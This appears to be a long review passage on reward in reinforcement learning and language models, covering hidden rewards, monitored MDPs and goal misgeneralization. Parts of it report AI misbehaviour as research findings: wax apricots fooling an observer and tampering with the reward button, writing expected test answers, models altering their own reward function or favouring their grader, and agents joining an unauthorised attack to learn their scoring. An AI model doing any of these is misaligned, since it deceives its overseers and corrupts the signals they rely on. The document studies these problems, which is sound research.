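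In these runs, different rewards could lead to different later attempts, so the researchers also gave six models the same five attempts at each programming problem and changed only the rewards. In 213 of the 360 combinations of problem and model, the model did no better than it did without earlier attempts. In another 133, it improved but did at least as well with reversed or random rewards as with true ones. True rewards did best in only 14. This count is coarse because it includes ties in the group of 133, and ties must have been common. Otherwise, chance alone would have made true rewards best in at least a third of the cases with improvement.

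One model seems to have mostly copied the attempts it was shown. Without any earlier attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts without rewards raised the figure to 34.3%. With true rewards the figure was 30.5%, and labelling all ten attempts as failures only reduced it to about 27%. The rewards did push the model towards good attempts and away from bad ones, but the largest effect of a reward was about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. The order of the attempts mattered more than the rewards. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

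The two studies agree that models register the rewards but disagree about how much this affects what the models do. Song and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the prompt influence the next word, and found that 29% of them responded differently to high and low rewards. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models. They allow that larger models might use rewards better and that other prompts might draw out a stronger response.

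Models can also react to a reward number in ways unrelated to learning. Adding the same amount to every reward shouldn't change which of two slot machines is better. A machine that pays 2 when the other pays 1 has the same advantage as one that pays −1 when the other pays −2. Yet *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that language models explored much more when the rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. Informative names for the options also made the models explore less, which improved their performance when the names pointed to the better option and seriously hurt it when they didn't. The study ran few repetitions, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

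Neither Song and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues tested whether a language model can discover what a signal means, because their prompts stated what the number measured. One could test this by replacing the word "reward" with a meaningless label and making low numbers good in half of the tasks. A model that worked out the meaning from its own attempts should do equally well in both halves, while a model that relied on the text it was trained on would pursue high numbers in every task.

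## Rewards that can only be checked at a cost

Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an agent whose observations don't depend on its reward, unlike those of a learner that decodes unfamiliar feedback. The agent has two actions and observes the same thing whichever it takes. Under one hypothesis, the first action always earns 1 and the second earns 0. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent can never learn from experience which is more likely.

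An agent that considers both hypotheses equally likely earns 0.5 per step on average, while an agent that knew the true environment from the start would earn 1. This shortfall is called *regret*, and here it never shrinks. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value would hide the regret without reducing it, because both actions would then have a reward of 0.5. The agent would still earn only half of what it could.

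### Rewards that some experiment can reveal

To remedy this, Kosoy restricts what can count as a reward. Someone who donates money to fight malaria in a distant country may never see the result, but the people it helps exist and their health can be measured. Nobody could measure the welfare of a being whose existence made no difference to anything observable. Kosoy therefore treats two situations as the same state, with the same reward, if every course of action would lead to the same observations with the same probabilities in both.

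The reward must also change without sudden jumps, and a coin toss between two states must have the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that every such reward function has an experiment that always ends and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

An agent's estimates can be correct on average even if each one is wrong. Suppose a fruit's benefit is 3 for its sugar plus 1 for its vitamins, and testing for either uses up the fruit. The agent can toss a coin to choose which to test for, then double the result. It gets 6 half the time and 2 half the time, which averages 4, the correct benefit. To get a reliable estimate, the agent needs to test several fruits of the same kind.

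In one of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the complete state of the world, including which metal each ball is made of, but it can't see its reward because it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier. It can find out by experimenting with the balls, and can then sort them by colour alone.

In another example, an agent wants to make paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control machinery that bends scrap metal, while mice inside cause damage. Sounds from the box give only a rough idea of what is happening. The agent can open a shutter and look through a window, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look sometimes to learn how to use the levers, but it must leave the shutter closed most of the time to keep any paperclips.

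Kosoy also proves a limit on the regret of an algorithm that picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability given the evidence, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. The algorithm then runs the experiment that estimates the reward, updates the probabilities and picks again. The proof assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, as the robot with the balls can, and that the experiment's expected length has a fixed upper limit.

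The proof also assumes that the agent can't make an irreversible mistake. A fatal poison, or anything else that can destroy the agent, breaks this assumption. Kosoy suggests that an adviser who knows the dangers could help the agent avoid them, but leaves the proof for such cases to future work.

### When a check pays for itself

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) deals with a simpler kind of cost. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to see the reward at a fixed cost $c$. The agent's objective is its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus the total cost of its checks.

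*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments. Evaluating whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. If the treatments seem almost equally good after 200 patients, evaluating another patient may not be worth the money.

A check is worth making if it is expected to improve later decisions by more than it costs. Suppose a cleaning robot's usual method is worth 3 per room. A new method is worth 5 in every room with probability 0.4, and otherwise 0 in every room. The robot can't judge the result itself, but its owner can inspect a room at a cost of 4. Without an inspection, the robot should keep to its usual method, because the new one is worth only 2 per room on average.

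If $n$ rooms are left, the robot can instead try the new method in the next room, have the owner inspect it, and use the better method in all the others. It can expect 2 − 4 = −2 from the first room and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 from each later one. The inspection therefore pays for itself when

$$-2 + 3.8\,(n-1) > 3n, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad n > 7.25.$$

The robot gains 10.2 on average from the inspection if 20 rooms are left, but loses 0.2 on average if seven are left. If it tried the new method without an inspection, it would lose 1 on average and learn nothing.

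The inspection loses value with every room the robot cleans, so the robot should ask for it immediately or not at all. Krueger and colleagues argue similarly that, for any repeated choice among the same options, the best plan is to check for a while and then stop for good. Deciding when to stop is harder if individual rewards are noisy. One more reading rarely changes which option looks best, so a program that evaluates only the next check may estimate its value as zero and stop too soon.

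Observation costs also make the agent lose more reward when it compares similar options. If it can see rewards at no cost, trying the slightly worse of two options loses only the small difference between them. If each observation has a cost, the agent loses that amount every time, however similar the options are. In the worst case, regret over $n$ steps must then grow in proportion to $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

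### Which rewards are worth checking

Some rewards are not worth checking, however easy they are to check. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve a player's moves. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two simple worlds in which the agent's only choice is between two routes. If the routes divide at the end, the agent needs to check only the rewards at the fork, but if they divide at the start, the rewards all along both routes matter.

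Krueger and colleagues tested several methods in a world where the path forks late. The methods that made a separate estimate of the value of checking each reward did better there, because they didn't check rewards that the agent would receive on either route. In a chain of states with a reward only at the end, the same methods earned more reward, but the total cost of their checks left them worse off overall. When the cost of checking was high, an agent that never checked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn that these tests were too limited to rank the methods.

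Schulze and Evans point out that standard exploration methods never lead an agent to check its rewards. An *optimistic* agent assumes that uncertain rewards are as high as they could plausibly be. Another common method picks one plausible hypothesis at random. An agent using either method then acts as if it were certain of its rewards, so it has no reason to check them. Kosoy's algorithm also picks hypotheses at random, but it avoids this problem by running its experiment after every episode.

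A program that learns the value of each action by trial and error also stops checking, because the same action always earns $c$ less with a check than without one. It then never learns what the checks would have shown, much as a rat that avoids a harmless food never learns that the food is safe.

Schulze and Evans developed a program that simulates possible futures, including what each check might reveal. With unlimited simulations, it would find the best policy given its initial beliefs. The method they built on checked far too little, because the later steps of its simulations did not use what earlier checks had revealed. Their improved version was close to optimal on small problems.

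### When something else decides what the agent sees

A household robot can't always pay to see its reward. Its owner may be out, or a sensor may be broken. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, developed a theory for such situations. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In the monitored version, the environment produces a reward $r^E$ at every step, but a separate process called the *monitor* determines what the agent sees:

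$$\hat{r}^E = M(r^E, s^M, a^M).$$

Here $s^M$ is the state of the monitor, such as whether the owner is at home, and $a^M$ is something the agent does to the monitor, such as asking for feedback. The agent may see the true reward $r^E$, a distorted version of it or nothing. It also receives a monitor reward, $r^M$, which is negative if getting feedback is penalised. The agent has to maximise the discounted total of $r^E + r^M$, including the rewards it never sees.

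The monitor affects only what the agent sees. If the robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill counts against it as much as if the owner had been watching, even if the floor dries before anyone returns.

Parisi and colleagues tested different ways of handling unseen rewards on a grid of 3 by 3 cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step of monitoring cost 0.2. Two of the three versions also had penalty cells with a reward of −10. In the first two versions, the agent could ask for monitoring at any step, while in the third it had to press a button on the grid to turn monitoring on or off. The best policy was to take a safe route to the goal and pay for as little monitoring as possible. In 100 runs, each method always led to the same behaviour:

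| How the agent treats an unseen reward | Simple grid | Grid with penalties | Grid with penalties and a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Pays for monitoring at the goal | Walks over penalty cells unmonitored | Walks over penalty cells, then turns monitoring on |
| Learns nothing from that step | Always pays for monitoring | Always pays for monitoring | Acts at random when monitoring is off |
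| Estimates it from rewards seen earlier | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

Without monitoring, an agent that counts unseen rewards as 0 records the same reward for a penalty cell as for a safe one, so it has no reason to avoid the penalty. Reaching the goal seems to be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without, so the agent uses monitoring only where it expects a positive reward.

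The successful method uses a *reward model*, which stores the average reward the agent has seen for each action in each state of the environment. The agent uses this average whenever the reward is hidden. The average doesn't depend on the monitor, so an agent that has seen the penalty while monitored also avoids it when unmonitored.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method eventually finds the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, which again rules out irreversible mistakes. It must be able to see the reward for every action in every state at least some of the time, and the rewards it sees must be true. Learning took longer than with visible rewards, up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy.

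If some rewards always stay hidden, there may be no policy that is best under every reward function that fits the agent's observations. Such a problem is *unsolvable* in this theory, as is Kosoy's example with two hypotheses. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that looks for the policy with the best worst case. For example, if the reward for crossing a room is always hidden and could be anything from −10 to 10, the agent treats it as −10 and takes another route if it can. The paper also gives the first guarantee of how well an agent will do in monitored problems after a limited amount of experience.

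### Guessing the rewards in unmonitored places

Planning for the worst case can be wasteful when an unmonitored place looks much like a familiar one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested whether an agent could apply what it had learned in one half of a room to the other half. Their simulated robot tended eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It received 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but it saw these rewards only in the left half of the room.

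The reward model was a neural network, which can estimate rewards for situations it has never encountered. After training on rewards from the left half, the robot watered the plants on the right almost as well. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot's observations didn't rule out that the plants on the right were better off dry. The robot succeeded because its network predicted similar rewards for plants that looked similar, which was correct in this case.

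The researchers then added cacti to the right half only, with a penalty of −1 for watering one. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often. It never saw the penalty, so further training couldn't correct the mistake.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and different for unfamiliar ones. The method repeatedly draws $N$ of these models and improves the policy using the average of the $k$ models that give it the lowest reward. Suppose that six of ten models predict a reward of 1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and four predict −1. The average of all ten is 0.2, which favours watering. The average of the lowest five is −0.6, and the lowest single prediction is −1, so a cautious robot does not water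 the plant.

They tested this in a room with ordinary plants and cacti in both halves and several new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half. Each kind's appearance was described by three numbers: 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus. A robot with a single reward model watered one of the new kinds, described by 1, 0, 0, about four times per episode, although the number varied greatly between runs. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated it as a "super-plant" because its description was the exact opposite of a cactus's. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than the single-model robot.

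This caution helps only if the new plants don't need water, which the robot had no way to find out. It also depends on the models making different predictions. In this test, the robot had seen in the monitored half that water harms some plants. If it had seen only plants that benefit from water, all 500 models might have been wrong about cacti in the same way, and even the most pessimistic prediction might have favoured watering them.

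### When the reading comes apart from the benefit

The reward models above learn from rewards that are true whenever the agent sees them. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes how this condition can fail. In its example, the designers of an AI system want it to put an apricot on a plate. The system receives camera images, and it gets a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. As long as the only way to get the reward is to put a real apricot there, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to do the task.

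Suppose there is an apricot on the plate half the time, and the observer presses the button 99% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there isn't. A press then raises the odds that there is an apricot from even to 99 to 1. Now suppose the system learns to make wax apricots that fool the observer, and puts one out whenever there is no real apricot. The observer now presses the button 99% of the time either way, so the odds after a press are still even. Each check takes as much effort as before but no longer gives information about whether there is a real apricot.

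The system could also take control of the button, change how a press affects the signal it receives, or control that signal directly. It might not be able to do any of this during training, in which case its behaviour in training wouldn't show whether it would do so later. A second sensor could detect tampering with the first, but only until the system could tamper with the second too.

Arbital discusses two possible solutions that no one had tested when the article was written. One is to tell the system for a while which of its rewards came from tampering, then see whether it avoids new kinds of tampering without being told. The other is to identify the hidden cause of the signal, the apricot itself, and make that the system's goal. In a comment in the article, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the first easier to try but is more hopeful that the second would still work if someone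 else interfered with the button.

Under Kosoy's approach, a real apricot can have a higher reward than a wax one because the two have different observable consequences. Whether it does depends on which experiment defines the reward. Looking at the plate gives the same result for both, while cutting the fruit open distinguishes them but ruins the apricot. Cutting also stops working once the system can make a fake with convincing flesh inside.

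## Features that merely accompany the reward in training

An AI system that makes wax apricots to fool an observer has at least learned what produces its reward signal. Most programs trained by reinforcement learning never observe that signal. During training, a network receives an observation $o$ and chooses an action $a$. A separate algorithm then uses the return $G$ to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

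$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

The last factor is the direction that moves the parameters toward making the action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A high return therefore makes the network more likely to repeat the action in response to similar observations. The return only scales the adjustment and is not an input to the network, which receives only $o$. Once training ends, the agent acts on whatever features of its observations accompanied reward during training, much as the evolved networks in the branching tree responded to a bright square.

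Suppose a coin and a wall always appear together where the agent gets its reward. The agent estimates how good a place is by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The small coin gives an input of 1, and the large wall gives an input of 3. If both weights start at zero, training changes each in proportion to its input, so the wall's weight ends up three times the coin's, and the wall contributes nine times as much to the estimate. The total is correct in training, but a coin without a wall gets only a tenth of its proper value, and a wall without a coin gets nine tenths of the value of the two together.

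### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of error in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the training rewarded. It happened even though the designers had specified the reward correctly.

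An agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the levels, but a simple program that always moved right, with some random jumps, got it in 55.5%.

The agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. A second network, which learned the value function during training, gave the highest values near the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies, although one had helped to train the other.

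Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's reliance on location. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Reliance on location was harder to remove in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

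In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

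A designer may not know which features to separate from the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent runs past a coin worth 10 in the middle of a level, its regret is 10, so the method selects more levels like that one. Selecting the levels with the lowest reward can fail, because an impossible level always gives 0 and the agent learns nothing from it. The paper reports that selecting by regret reduces goal misgeneralization. But the method can find a misleading feature only if the simulator can produce levels where the feature and the reward appear one without the other.

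### Lines, gems and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, so it seemed to have learned the colour of its goal rather than its shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the comparison was uneven. The agent received a shrunken image in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and training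 mazes.

Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. The likely reason is that the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow consists of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line equally well through either channel, so the choice between them is arbitrary. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks just like the yellow one it trained on, while an agent that relies on the red channel can hardly detect the green line and goes to the gem.

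If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In mazes with black backgrounds, preference for the green line explained 56% of the variation in preference for the yellow gem. Colour channels therefore account for much, but not all, of the behaviour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

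Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure colour. They searched many measurements for oddities, so finding some isn't surprising, but 1,000 mazes per pair is enough to rule out luck in the tests. If one training run in 512 produces a particular odd preference, a developer who trains and tests 100 agents has about an 18% chance of seeing it.

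### Goals left over from earlier training

Many AI systems are trained in several stages with different goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of training with simple agents in mazes, where the goals were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in black, red or blue. They trained 12 agents on one goal and 96 on two goals in succession, then tested each agent on every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

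The agents' preferences were consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found.

The agent kept the values it had learned in the first stage through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew and the agent learned less about the new feature. A simple model of animal learning, of the kind that partly inspired Brown and Young's method, produces the same pattern. In this model, an object's attraction is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until the total is 1.

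| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then black diamond | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, red already provides half the required attraction when the new stage begins, so the diamond gains only 0.25. The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage contradicts it. An agent's behaviour on its latest task may therefore reveal little about the goals it kept from earlier ones.

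### Showing the agent its reward

If these agents go wrong because they can't see the reward, a designer could try including it in their observations. Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, raised this possibility in an online discussion, imagining a small light in the corner of a person's vision that comes on whenever they do something that increases the number or fitness of their descendants. The light would probably help people judge which plans are promising, though it wouldn't make the plans for them. Ngo also warned that people might come to want the light itself, then find out that a physical device controls it and tamper with the device. The designer would also eventually have to remove the reward from the agent's observations if the agent had to work without supervision.

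Another participant objected that the benefit of an action can depend on what the agent does later, and that some programs get a reward only when a game ends, which is too late to use it in that game. The participant later suggested joining several games into one episode, so that the agent could see the rewards from earlier games while playing later ones.

Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes an experiment in which an agent sees its reward from the previous step throughout training. The experimenter then changes the displayed reward and observes what the agent pursues. If the agent continued to pursue the old reward, it would have stored its goal internally, whereas if it pursued the new one, it would be taking its goal from the display. Hubinger also suggests comparing these agents with some that never see a reward and some that see the reward for each action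 in advance.

The second result would still be ambiguous. An agent might follow the altered display because it wanted a high number, or because it treated the number as evidence about its task. As with the lamp and the levers, one could separate these explanations by letting the agent change the display and nothing else, since only an agent that wanted the number itself would have a reason to do so.

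### Whether reward becomes the aim

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward shapes an agent but usually doesn't become its aim. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to, because it has never been rewarded for planning to press buttons. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care less about rubbish.

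Some mathematical proofs guarantee that a learning program will eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replied that these proofs assume the agent tries everything, including actions that would kill it or get it addicted. *Reward Function Design* similarly points out that people may refuse an addictive drug even though it would trigger a strong reward signal in the brain, because they judge plans by their learned value function, which rates taking the drug as bad. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's effects, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

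Critics answered that training favours whatever earns the most reward. If the person with the button sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that aims for button presses will earn more than one that aims for clean rooms. In the essay, Turner responds that selection for reward also favours everything that reliably accompanies reward, so wanting the reward itself has no special advantage. This reply is strong when reward and task almost always coincide, but it weakens as the agent encounters more cases where they differ. Its strength also depends on whether the agent understands early in training that its reward exists.

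Other critics objected that the argument covers only some kinds of agent. A program that plans by calculating the reward of each possible future does aim for reward. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods like the update rule at the start of this section.

Turner further concedes in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that a language model has read about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, so it could think about reward from the start, and training could strengthen those thoughts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously as a system's main aim. He distinguishes reward-seeking from *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. In an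 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner cites this as evidence for his view, but acknowledges that nobody has tested well for models that seek reward without tampering.

In the discussion of that essay, one reader proposed a position between the two. On this view, OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task", but its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The model might therefore tamper with tests without caring about the reward signal itself.

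### Language models and their graders

A model that aims to satisfy its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) looks the same as one that aims to help its user, as long as the answers that score well are also the ones that help. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that telling the two apart requires asking how the model would have behaved in other circumstances.

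Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created such circumstances by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the ordinary way. The other set reversed these preferences. The measure was

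$$\text{gap} = P(\text{compact} \mid \text{grader wants it}) - P(\text{compact} \mid \text{leadership wants it}).$$

If the first copy wrote compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the leadership.

The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost.

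The researchers checked the measure on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second model that was a weaker exploiter. These results are evidence against the idea that language models learn only to do tasks, but they don't settle the dispute with Turner, because the measure counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

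Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents that joined an unauthorised attack most often did so to learn how their evaluation was scored (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

### Generating several candidate rewards

An agent that knew its training was consistent with more than one goal could look for evidence to decide between them. Stuart Armstrong offered $100 for the best reference to a system that could discover the alternatives itself. In CoinRun, such a system would have to produce both "get the coin" and "go to the far right" from the game data alone. He ruled out methods that start with a list of possible rewards or of features such as coins and walls, because someone would already have done the difficult part.

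Two methods from image classification come close. Teney and colleagues train several models and penalize them for relying on the same features. DivDis, a method by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains one model with several outputs. The outputs must all fit the labelled examples, but their predictions on new, unlabelled images must be as independent of each other as possible. The cautious plant-watering robots in the previous section used many reward models, but their training did not push those models to rely on different features.

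Armstrong and his colleagues built a system for CoinRun called ACE. It first learned which situations gave a reward in ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. From this it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end. A person could look at an example of each and pick the correct one. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. Another version, without human help, maximised the average of the two candidates, so it tried to reach both the coin and the right end. It got the coin in 65.4% of levels.

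Armstrong and colleagues call the problem solvable, but their evidence comes from one game with two obvious candidates, and ACE is proprietary. They also didn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from the wrong goal rather than from enemies and obstacles. They expect later versions to choose the right candidate without a person. Such a version would need some other evidence or assumption, because both candidates fit every reward the agent received in training.
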